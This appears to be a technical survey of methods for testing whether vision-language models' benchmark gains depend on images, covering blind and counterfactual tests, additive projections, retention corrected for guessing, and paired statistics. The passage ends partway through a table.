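# Image perturbation tests for multimodal score gains: which shortcuts they catch and which they miss

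## What it means for a score gain to depend on the image

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, usually a question about the image, and answers in text. Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. When further training raises the score on, say, MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the model may have become better at reading diagrams. It may also have improved at algebra, used question wording that gives answers away, or only learned to write its answer in the place where the marking program extracts it. Image perturbation tests remove, swap or alter the image and record what happens to the answers, and are meant to show which of these explanations holds.

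### Models that answered from the question alone

The worry is about ten years old and comes from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering free-form questions about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that in the most popular dataset of the time, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would be right 87% of the time without using the photograph or the rest of the question. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and few people ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. The text prior is what one can guess about an answer from the question, the answer options and general knowledge.

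Goyal and colleagues built a balanced dataset in response. For each question, crowd workers looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that receives only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get at least one wrong. The balance was incomplete because workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the second photograph had the same answer as the first. Counterfactual pairs are a stricter form of this kind of pairing, in which the two images differ in a single fact.

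Models trained on the old dataset did worse on the new one. A question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and a similar model that also received the image fell from 54.4% to 47.6%. Goyal and colleagues took the drop as evidence that existing models had learned to exploit text priors, which seems right. But the gap between the two models was 6.2 points on both datasets, so the new test removed points that hadn't come from the images without changing how much the images contributed. The gap widened to 7.8 points only when the researchers retrained both models on a balanced set of the same size.

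### What a reward for the final answer leaves out

Many recent gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the method under that name. The model answers a question and receives a fixed reward if a program finds that its answer matches the known one, and nothing otherwise. In the version for images that *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes, the model gets an image and a question, writes out its reasoning, and puts its final answer in a marked box, which the program checks.

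A common algorithm for turning these rewards into learning is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in text-only models. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ answers, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an "advantage", its reward relative to the others in the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

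Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model produces five answers and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of roughly +1.2, and each wrong one roughly −0.8. If all five answers are right or all five are wrong, the rewards are identical, so there is nothing to learn from them.

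Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If the question asks for the long side of a right triangle, one of the two right answers might read the short sides, 3 and 4, off the diagram, while the other ignores the diagram and guesses 5 because textbook triangles so often have a long side of 5. Both answers get an advantage of +1.2, so training makes the guess more likely in the same way, and with the same weight, as the reading. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of physics problems with diagrams, calls this a failure of credit assignment, because a reward for the final answer does not show whether the answer came from visual evidence, a text prior or some other shortcut.

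In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on plots of labelled points, with questions such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is. A second arm had the same images, reward and training budget, but each prompt also included a caption from which the model could read the answer. After 30 steps, 97 to 99% of the captioned arm's training answers were correct. The researchers then tested both arms with images alone, on plots more crowded than any in training. Accuracy had risen by 32 percentage points in the arm without captions and by 12 in the arm with them, a difference that the training reward did not reveal.

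Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show whether a gain depends on the image. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) followed three families of models from the base model through supervised training to reinforcement learning. Average benchmark accuracy rose at each stage. The paper measured vision as the share of questions that a model gets right with the image but wrong with a black one. Neither this share nor accuracy on text-only mathematics rose consistently.

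### Three claims in one number

"Training raised accuracy by ten points" means only that the score rose, but readers can easily infer that the model's answers need the image at test and that the model learned the improvement from images. Ye and colleagues rightly insist on separating these three claims. In a small model, blind training (training with every image removed or emptied, then testing with real ones) gave them about half of the ordinary gain, but the gain from blind training nearly vanished when they removed the test images. So an improvement can need the image at test without having come from images. The reverse is also possible. A model might learn from training photographs that a certain bird has red legs, then answer questions about its legs without a photograph.

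An ungrounded gain is a rise in score that does not come from better use of visual evidence. Given the two cases just described, this could mean either that the gain does not need the image at test time or that the model did not learn it from images, so the term is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which.

### The image-dependent gain

For the need at test there is a simple calculation. Measure accuracy before and after training, once with the images and once without them (the second figure is the blind accuracy), and subtract one gain from the other:

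$$\text{image-dependent gain} = (A^{\text{image}}_{\text{after}} - A^{\text{image}}_{\text{before}}) - (A^{\text{blind}}_{\text{after}} - A^{\text{blind}}_{\text{before}})$$

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With images | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Without images | 35% | 44% | 9 points |
| Difference | 15 points | 16 points | 1 point |

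The raw gain is 10 points, but the image-dependent gain is only 1. The model does use images: having them raised its score by 15 points before training and by 16 points after.

Papers often report only the difference between a single model's scores with and without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), for instance, finds that restoring the image adds between 16 and 45 points, depending on the model. This difference shows that the benchmark requires images, but it doesn't show what a round of training changed.

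An average can also hide differences between subjects. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a system's accuracy with and without images on MMMU, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects. In accounting, where the image contains figures that the question does not repeat, accuracy was 56.7% with images and 36.7% without. In art, it was 56.7% with images and 63.3% without, so the images may have lowered accuracy. Changing the mix of subjects would therefore change the overall difference even if the model stayed the same.

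Subtracting the blind gain from the ordinary gain is valid only if whatever raised the blind score also raised the ordinary one. In the invented example, the 9 points of blind gain might all come from questions that the model already answered correctly with the image. Better guessing would then have contributed nothing to the 10-point rise, and the estimated image-dependent gain of 1 point would be far too low. Checking this requires comparing answers question by question, because the total scores don't show which answers changed.

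### Where ungrounded gains come from

Eight sources come up repeatedly. The sky, frisbee and racket examples come from *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021), a study of shortcuts in visual question answering. The other examples are invented.

- Text prior: to a question about the colour of the sky, the model answers "blue" without using the photograph.
- Answer-option cue: a question about a chest X-ray offers one lung disease and three fractures of the foot.
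- Memorised test item: the training data contained the benchmark question together with its answer, and the model repeats it.
- Format gain: the model used to write "so it must be 12 or thereabouts", which the marking program could not parse, and now it puts 12 in the box.
- Better general reasoning: the model could always read 3 and 4 off the triangle, and now it also works out the 5.
- Leaked caption: the prompt contains the words "a red bus at a stop", and the question asks for the colour of the bus.
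- Image-side shortcut, a feature of the image that correlates with the answer but is not the evidence the question asks about: the model says "yes" because the photograph contains a frisbee, a tree, a hand and a cap.
- Joint shortcut, a cue that works only when text and image are combined: the model says "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket.

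Leaked test questions and learned patterns in the dataset are hard to tell apart in practice. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that just mentioning a benchmark's name in the prompt raised accuracy significantly. They suspect both causes, and the finding fits either.

Text can reveal what an image shows without looking like a caption. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) examines training examples in which a model calls image tools as it reasons, and tests how much of the answer can be found in the text around those calls. A judge model answered 51.2% of the questions correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the image added, and 73.1% with the surrounding text added instead of the image. The text and the image therefore raised accuracy about equally, but the text did not simply duplicate the image, since each succeeded on about a tenth of the examples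 where the other failed.

Format gains are common enough that developers account for them in training. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), which describes an open multimodal model, reports giving part of the reward for correct format because models at that stage often lost marks for right answers in the wrong format. Format seldom explains the whole gain, though. Xiang and colleagues found that after one model's format reward had reached 90%, the model gained a further 21 points on one mathematics benchmark and nearly 10 on another.

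Subtracting the blind gain also doesn't reliably remove a format gain. On tasks with several images per question, the system in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* failed to produce a readable answer 44.5% of the time, against 1.7% without the images. If more training fixed this, accuracy with images would jump while blind accuracy barely moved. The subtraction would then show a large image-dependent gain, even though the model saw no better than before. Better general reasoning can also be miscounted as an image-dependent gain. Without the diagram, the model lacks the numbers it needs for the calculation, so calculating better raises only the score with images.

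It is not yet known how much of a typical gain comes from better general reasoning, and the share seems to vary with the task and the training recipe. Xiang and colleagues wrote each physics problem in several versions, from all text to all image. After ordinary training with images, one model rose from 9.9% to 18.3% on the text version and from 6.4% to 10.8% on the image version, which looks much more like an improvement in physics than in vision. By contrast, *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning mainly improved perception when the model had first had strong training on text reasoning. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained models to act in four simulated environments and found that they also became better at answering visual questions about those environments.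 The information available in the image encoder hardly changed, but the later language layers used it better. Whether this counts as better vision depends partly on how the term is defined, but the models did make better use of visual evidence, so the gain is grounded in the image.

Shortcuts that use the image are the most awkward, because a model that relies on them does need the image. Dancette and colleagues searched the training half of the balanced VQA dataset for simple rules that link words and visible objects to answers. They found about 1.12 million, roughly 90% of which combined words with objects. One rule answers "tennis" when the question mentions a sport and the image contains a racket. It was right in 98% of the cases where it applied, in both the training data and new data. It fails when a photograph contains a racket but the question asks about the sport field in the background,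 which is for soccer. The models they tested did markedly worse on such exceptions. Those models date from 2021 or earlier, and a rule's presence in a dataset does not prove that a current model follows it. Still, balancing the questions had not removed the shortcuts. Removing the image would not expose this kind either, because the rule applies only when a racket is visible.

Researchers use six families of tests to separate these causes. Only blind training addresses whether a model learned from images. The other five examine what the model's answers depend on at test time, or what the benchmark's questions require.

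- Removing the image at test, or replacing it with an empty one
- Comparing the model with a text-only model
- Image swap: giving the model an image that belongs to another test item
- Counterfactual pairs
- Masking objects, regions, or one image out of several
- Blind training

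## What removing information can prove, and how to score it

Most of these tests remove information from the model's input and measure how much accuracy is left. If a model without images does much better than guessing, the text alone is enough to answer some of the questions. If its accuracy falls to chance, this shows only that this model could not get the answers from the text. With the image restored, it may still use the image in a way that has nothing to do with the evidence the question asks about.

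### What a failed baseline leaves open

Researchers working on text met this problem in natural language inference, where a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each item, such as the hypothesis. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the usual procedure, which is to choose the part to keep, cut every training and test item down to it, train a new model from scratch and test it on the cut-down items. High accuracy means that unintended patterns are enough to solve some of the dataset.

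Blind accuracy differs a little from the accuracy of a new model trained on questions alone, which can use any text cue in the training data that it is able to learn. Blind accuracy comes from testing an existing model without the image, so it reflects only the text cues that model has already learned.

Neither result establishes what a model does with the whole input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, notes that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists but doesn't show that models use it. A model that answers "2" to "How many" questions without the photograph, because that is the usual answer, may still count the objects when it has the photograph. To test what a model uses, researchers change part of the input and check whether the answer changes, an approach that *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to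 Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) traces to earlier work on inference.

Feng and colleagues were more concerned with baselines that fail. They altered SNLI, a large inference dataset, by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words together gave away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
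| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a single code word does not narrow down the answer for a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis. With both code words, a model can reach 100% without understanding either sentence.

The researchers then found a milder case in the original data. A classifier reached 88.3% accuracy on SNLI with both sentences, 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain over the hypothesis alone equals 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model failed, which researchers would normally call "hard". In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun was "camera". "Camera" does not contradict crying, but the training data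 often paired premises about children smiling at a camera with hypotheses that had them crying.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of tests for inference datasets, accepts that a dataset may still contain cues even if models score near chance on partial input. This point applies equally to images and questions.

### A model that passes without finding the dog

A hypothetical benchmark has 400 photographs, each showing a dog. Half come with the question "Is the dog outside?" and half with "Is the dog inside?". All the outdoor photographs happen to be bright and all the indoor ones dark, and each combination of question and brightness occurs 100 times.

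| | Bright photograph | Dark photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "outside" | yes | no |
| "inside" | no | yes |

Suppose a model uses only the last word of the question and the average brightness of the image. The word alone gives 50% accuracy, because half the answers to each question are "yes", and brightness alone also gives 50%. Together they give 100%, even though the model never locates the dog or anything else in the photograph. This joint shortcut has the same structure as the code words.

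Replacing every photograph with a grey canvas removes the variation in brightness, so the model gives one fixed answer to each question and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A model that finds the dog and checks its surroundings would show the same drop, so the brightness model passes the blind test as if it were grounded.

Calculating the image-dependent gain doesn't reveal this shortcut either. If training raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 100% with images and left its blind accuracy at 50%, the whole 50-point gain would count as image-dependent. That is correct, since the gain depends on having the image at test. The model also learned it from images, so the gain isn't ungrounded in either of the two specific senses. But the model doesn't use the relevant evidence, and it will fail on a photograph of a dog in a garden at night.

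Removing the image can expose text priors, answer-option cues, captions left in the prompt and memorised items that the model recognises from their text, because all of these still support accuracy without the image. The test cannot expose shortcuts that rely on the image, either alone or combined with the text, such as the racket rule, because the model can't use them once the image is removed.

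### Combinations and sums

A more refined approach is to test whether a model's accuracy depends on combining text and image, or whether separate contributions from each would do as well. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed a way to measure this for classifiers, which score every possible answer. If $f(t,v)$ is the score a model gives an answer for text $t$ and image $v$, the model is additive when $f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$, so that each image adds the same amount to the answer's score whatever the text.

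Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), finds the additive function closest to a trained model. It runs the model on every text with every image, including the mismatched ones, which takes $N^2$ runs for $N$ test items. The new score for item $i$ is

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k)$$

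The first term is the text's average score across all images, and the second is the image's average score across all texts. Both include the overall average, so the formula subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive function has a smaller squared error over the $N^2$ combinations. The last step is to compare the new scores' accuracy with the original model's.

Two small cases show how it works. A positive score means "yes" and a negative one "no".

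| | Text-only model, bright | Text-only model, dark | Brightness model, bright | Brightness model, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "outside" | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| "inside" | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

For the text-only model, the row averages are +1 and −1, and the column averages and the overall average are 0. The new score for "outside" with a bright photograph is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, the same as before, and the other three scores don't change either. For the brightness model, every average is 0, so all four new scores are 0. The two answers then tie, and accuracy drops to chance.

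Some rules that combine text and image give the same answers after EMAP. For example, a model might answer "yes" only when the question has "outside" and the photograph is bright, with scores of +1, −1, −1 and −1. EMAP changes these to +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the four answers do not change. Unchanged accuracy under EMAP therefore shows only that a sum of separate text and image scores would have been enough. With one yes-or-no feature in the text and one in the image, there are 16 possible rules, and Hessel and Lee note that an additive model can reproduce 14. The other two depend on whether the features match, as the earlier brightness rule does. Additive rules become rare as the number of features grows. With three features in the text and three in the image, Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million random rules and found none that an additive model fitted perfectly.

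On real data, EMAP lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, a vision-language classifier from 2019, from 70.3% to 40.5% on the balanced VQA dataset. It caused a noticeable drop on only one of seven tasks built from social media posts. On another of the seven, judging the sentiment of tweets, the best model that could combine text and image scored 80.9%, and it still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed all combinations. A linear model that can only add text and image scored 76.1%, so almost none of the better model's 4.8-point lead came from combining them.

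This is a useful warning about gains, because the stronger model could combine text and image but improved for other reasons. However, EMAP, like a grey canvas, cannot distinguish the brightness model from one that finds the dog. Under EMAP, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% for either model, because both combine the question with the image. EMAP is also awkward to apply to current models. A sample of 500 items takes 250,000 runs, and the method needs scores over a fixed list of answers, which a model that writes out its reasoning before a free-form answer does not directly provide.

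### Shuffling the images

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, also paired questions with the wrong images, but to measure how far a model relies on one kind of input. They replaced each item's image with one drawn at random from the test set, repeated this five times per item and averaged the accuracy. The score for images is

$$P = \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{shuffled}}}{Z}$$

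The paper suggests two choices for $Z$. The task version uses 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common training answer, so that $P$ is a share of the possible improvement. The model version uses $A_{\text{image}}$, so that a model does not get a higher score simply for being more accurate. The brightness model scores 50% with shuffled photographs, because half of the replacements have the same brightness as the original. Its Perceptual Score is 1 in the task version and 0.5 in the model version. A model that finds the dog would get the same two scores.

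Gat and colleagues preferred shuffling because it has nothing to tune, whereas a blank image requires choosing a colour. Across several datasets, they found that newer, more accurate models for visual question answering and visual dialogue tended to rely less on the image than their predecessors. Those models are now old, but the result shows accuracy can rise while reliance on images falls.

A kind of input can score low either because the model ignores it or because it carries too little information, as Gat and colleagues' *Appendix* shows with synthetic data. *SHAPE* (2022), which proposes alternative scores, argues that shuffling creates a different dataset, in which images are unrelated to the questions or answers. It adds that replacements from the same class and from other classes affect the score in opposite directions, so averaging can hide both effects.

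### Correcting for guesses

The simplest summary of a blind test is blind accuracy divided by accuracy with images, a ratio also called the "mirage score". This ratio doesn't correct for guessing. On two-option questions, a model that scores 66% with images and 50% without has a ratio of 0.76, even though random guessing would also score 50%.

A simple model of guessing leads to a correction. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)c$, which gives $k = (a-c)/(1-c)$. Blind retention is the share of this knowledge that survives without the image:

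$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{k_{\text{blind}}}{k_{\text{image}}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

The factor $1-c$ cancels. For multiple-choice questions, $c$ is the average of 1 divided by the number of options. For free-form answers, it is usually 0. Models don't divide questions neatly into known and guessed ones, so $k$ is only a rough measure of knowledge, but the correction sets the retention of a pure guesser to zero.

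Ye and colleagues applied this formula to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, before doing any training of their own. They audited seven benchmarks, separating multiple-choice from free-form questions in those that have both. The table leaves out MMMU's 62 free-form questions, which were too few to be informative.

| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected retention (95% interval) |
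|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.74) |
| MathVerse, free-form | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0% | 0.34 | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.46) |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.34) |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.82 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| HallusionBench | 59.8% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 0.79 | −0.26 (−0.67 to 0.04) |
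| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.56) |
| MathVista, free-form | 50.4% | 11.5% | 0% | 0.23 | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) |

Before the correction for guessing, retention is almost the same on BLINK, which concentrates on perception, and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, at 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction, it is 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse. Most of the blind score on BLINK came from guessing, whereas on MathVerse the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy without the diagrams. MMStar filtered out questions that text alone could answer, and its corrected retention is close to zero, as expected.

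Retention depends heavily on the choice of $c$. HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions, so 50% seems the right reference, which gives a retention of −0.26. Treating the same answers as free-form, with a reference of 0, gives 0.79. Even for free-form answers, 0 is an approximation. When Ye and colleagues replaced their plots of labelled points with grey canvases, each untrained model gave the same default answer to every question. The 3B model's default was a coordinate that was right for 2.5 to 8% of the questions, while the 7B model's was 0, which was never correct, so it scored 0%.

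The ratio also becomes useless when accuracy with images is close to chance. InternVL3-9B, another open model, scored 29.4% on a set of multiple-choice questions where chance was 26.8%. Its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored 13.5% on the same questions, below chance even with the images, so its retention is undefined.

Retention can fall after training even when a model gets worse. Ye and colleagues trained the 7B model only on plots of points. Its accuracy on MathVista then fell from 68.2% to 53.2% with images and from 36.6% to 25.8% without them, while retention fell from 0.37 to 0.22. Images added 27 points to accuracy after training, down from 32, although the drop in retention alone would suggest that the model had learned to rely more on them. Retention is therefore worth reporting only alongside the accuracies used to calculate it.

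### When a gain is small

The difference between a model's accuracy before and after further training equals its gains minus its losses, so losses need reporting too, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* points out for a similar comparison. In one of Ye and colleagues' longer runs, on 601 geometry problems with diagrams, accuracy was 43.1% after 100 training steps and 43.6% after 400. That is a net gain of three correct answers, but 70 answers had changed from wrong to right and 67 from right to wrong, for a total of 137 changes.

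Because both measurements use the same questions, the uncertainty depends on the number of changed answers. If the model gains $g$ answers and loses $l$ out of $n$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error here is about 1.9 points, so the 95% interval for the half-point gain runs from roughly −3.3 to +4.3. Even if only 60 of 600 answers had changed, a gain would have to exceed about 2.5 points for the interval to exclude zero. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would make the interval wider than necessary.

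For retention and other quantities whose intervals have no simple formula, researchers use the bootstrap. They draw $n$ questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must use the same questions for every model and condition, so all four accuracies in an image-dependent gain come from the same draw. Questions that share a scene must be drawn together because their answers are not independent. Ye and colleagues therefore resampled whole scenes, each with both of its image versions.

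### Seeds and tests for no effect

An interval over questions treats the trained model as fixed, so it does not show what another training run would produce. Finding that out requires repeating the training with different seeds, which set the order of the data and the random sampling of answers. Two runs can have the same score and still differ in many answers. Hessel and Lee retrained a tweet classifier and got nearly the same score, 53.2 against 53.4, but the two versions agreed on only 75.5% of the items.

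With few seeds, even a consistent difference can be inconclusive. Ye and colleagues compared training on questions that describe a point, such as "the lowest point", with training on questions that name it. Across three seeds, accuracy was 5.5, 1.0 and 6.0 percentage points higher with the descriptive questions. The average is 4.2 points, but the 95% interval over seeds runs from −2.7 to 11.0. Rerunning the same seed doesn't help much, because it mainly measures how reproducible a run is.

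An interval that includes zero does not prove that there was no gain, because a small test set gives wide intervals even when there was one. To support a claim of no gain, researchers can use an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large a change would matter and check whether the 90% interval lies entirely within that band. Ye and colleagues chose a band of ±5 points. After ordinary training with images, their 3B model improved by 1.8 points at reading the coordinates of a named point, measured by pair accuracy, the share of image pairs with both answers right. The interval ran from −0.3 to 4.0 points, so the result counts as equivalent to zero. The band is fairly wide, since a real improvement of 3 points would also fit inside it. The researchers set the band before pilot training but chose the test procedure afterwards.

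### Ceilings and unreadable answers

A score close to 100% leaves little room for a gain. On a task about reading tables, the untrained 7B model already had both answers right for 99.3% of the image pairs, and training with images left the figure unchanged. Training may still have improved table reading, because the score could have risen by at most 0.7 points. For the same reason, two models whose reading improves equally can show very different gains if one starts near 100%.

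Format gains cause the opposite problem by making a before-and-after difference too large. In the main geometry experiment, training with images raised the 3B model's accuracy from 17.5% to 41.3%, averaged over three runs. But the marking program could not extract an answer from 104 of the untrained model's 601 responses. On the other 497 questions, the gain was 20.0 points rather than 23.8, so about 44 of the 143 additional correct answers came from those 104 questions.

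The 44 aren't necessarily all format gains, since the model may also have become better at those problems. If the untrained model would have been right on 21% of the unreadable answers, as it was on the readable ones, easier extraction would account for about 22 correct answers, or nearly 4 points of the total gain. That assumption is hard to check without reading the responses by hand.

Reporting the share of unreadable answers before and after training, with and without images, would at least show where the problem occurs. The marking program must also stay the same throughout. Ye and colleagues revised theirs during the study and rescored most of their results, and the revision alone changed the accuracy of individual runs by up to 4.3 points.

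## Taking the image away at test time

The simplest perturbation is to ask the question again without its image. Researchers either send the question alone or replace the image with a white, grey or black canvas or random noise. The same model can look almost independent of the image under one version and almost wholly dependent on it under another, but papers often treat the versions as interchangeable. For instance, *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on nine benchmarks with no image, a white image and noise, then averaged the three results into one baseline.

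### An empty canvas is still an image

A vision-language model turns an image into a run of tokens and processes them together with the question's tokens. A grey canvas still produces image tokens, so the input keeps its usual layout and loses only the content. The question alone, with no image tokens, is an unusual input for a model whose language part changed during training with images. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) therefore gives such models a null image instead of no image. It also tests black, white and noise images and takes the majority answer of the four. The majority answer is steadier than the answer to any single image, but it hides disagreements among the four.

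In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), models choose a driving action from a picture of the road. SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action on 90.3% of frames after the researchers replaced the road with a grey rectangle, but on only 9.7% after they removed the image. Its choice depended mostly on whether there was an image at all. The grey-rectangle test alone would suggest that SmolVLM hardly uses the image, while the removal test alone would suggest that SmolVLM depends on it.

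The researchers also tested five larger models on 144 frames each. The table shows the share of frames on which each model's action stayed the same.

| Model | Blank image | Noise | No image | Same image again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 97.9% |
| Cosmos3 (33B) | 22.2% | 9.0% | 22.2% | 87.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
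| Kimi K3 | 22.9% | 18.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% |

The choice of version did not change the total for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The last column is needed to interpret the result for Kimi K3, the newest of the five. It repeated its action on only 20.8% of frames when given the identical image twice, so we can't tell from its 22.9% agreement under a blank image whether it uses the road. A removal test on a model with random outputs needs a second run with the image unchanged.

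### Refusals and default answers

A model without its image can refuse to answer, give a default answer, or answer as if the image were there. Its response depends on what replaces the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding. They then removed the X-ray, or replaced it with a fixed noise image or a photograph of a cat.

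Gemma-4-26B refused all 1,852 questions when there was no image. It refused 840 with noise and 1,599 with the cat photograph, usually with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". It answered "No" to the rest. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "Yes" to 30.5% of the questions and kept 64.3% of the answers it had got right with the X-ray. With noise or the cat photograph, it answered only "No", so the only correct answers it kept were "No" answers.

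A model that always answers "No" without the X-ray would be right on 750 of the 1,852 questions, or 40.5%. But it would score 0% on one block of 452 questions, where every finding is present. That would look like complete dependence on the image even if the model could barely read an X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues are right to warn that the change in accuracy depends on what a model answers when it has no X-ray. The test is easier to interpret when nothing changes. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" to every question with the X-ray and kept all its correct answers under every replacement.

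Models may not answer "unknown" when the image is missing, even if they are given that option. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added an "unknown" option to yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. With no image, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it. When the researchers mixed noise into the photograph at 75% strength, the two models chose it 78% and 81% of the time, respectively. When the researchers instead blacked out 75% of the photograph, the rates were only 9% and 5%. The other five models chose "unknown" at most 16% of the time in any condition.

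Some models describe a scene that isn't there. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model had to judge whether a statement followed from an image. For an entirely black image and a statement about basketball players, its explanation described the image as showing two people in basketball jerseys.

Researchers also have to decide how to score answers outside the permitted options. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) has models rate words for concreteness on a scale of 1 to 5 with no image, a white image, a noise image or one of several kinds of real image. It discards ratings outside the scale and treats a word with no valid rating as missing. If invalid ratings are more common in one condition, the scores for different conditions are calculated from different sets of words. Counting refusals as wrong answers avoids this, but it makes a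 model that refuses to answer without the image look more dependent on images than one that guesses. It seems best to report refusals separately and give accuracy both with refusals excluded and with them counted as wrong.

### High scores without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues used silent removal. They left out the image and kept the rest of the prompt, which still named the dataset and told the model to answer from the image. On five of the six benchmarks, the prompt also required the model to select exactly one answer, which discouraged refusals. They tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The figure ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

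Models also invented images without such pressure. The researchers wrote 200 open-ended questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to the models without images or further instructions. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, the models gave confident visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, supplied a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342". Adding an ordinary instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. So blind accuracy depends on the wording around the question, and papers that use different prompts may not be measuring the same thing.

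These ratios are not corrected for guessing. This matters most for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, because all 430 of its questions in the test were yes-or-no. The correction makes less difference to ratios near the top of the range. For example, a fall from 70% to 69.3% gives a ratio of 0.99 before correction and 0.965 after.

Asadi and colleagues give enough counts to make the correction for three of the multiple-choice benchmarks. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts, assuming five options per question on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical examinations) and four on MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). These columns do not appear in the paper.

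| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
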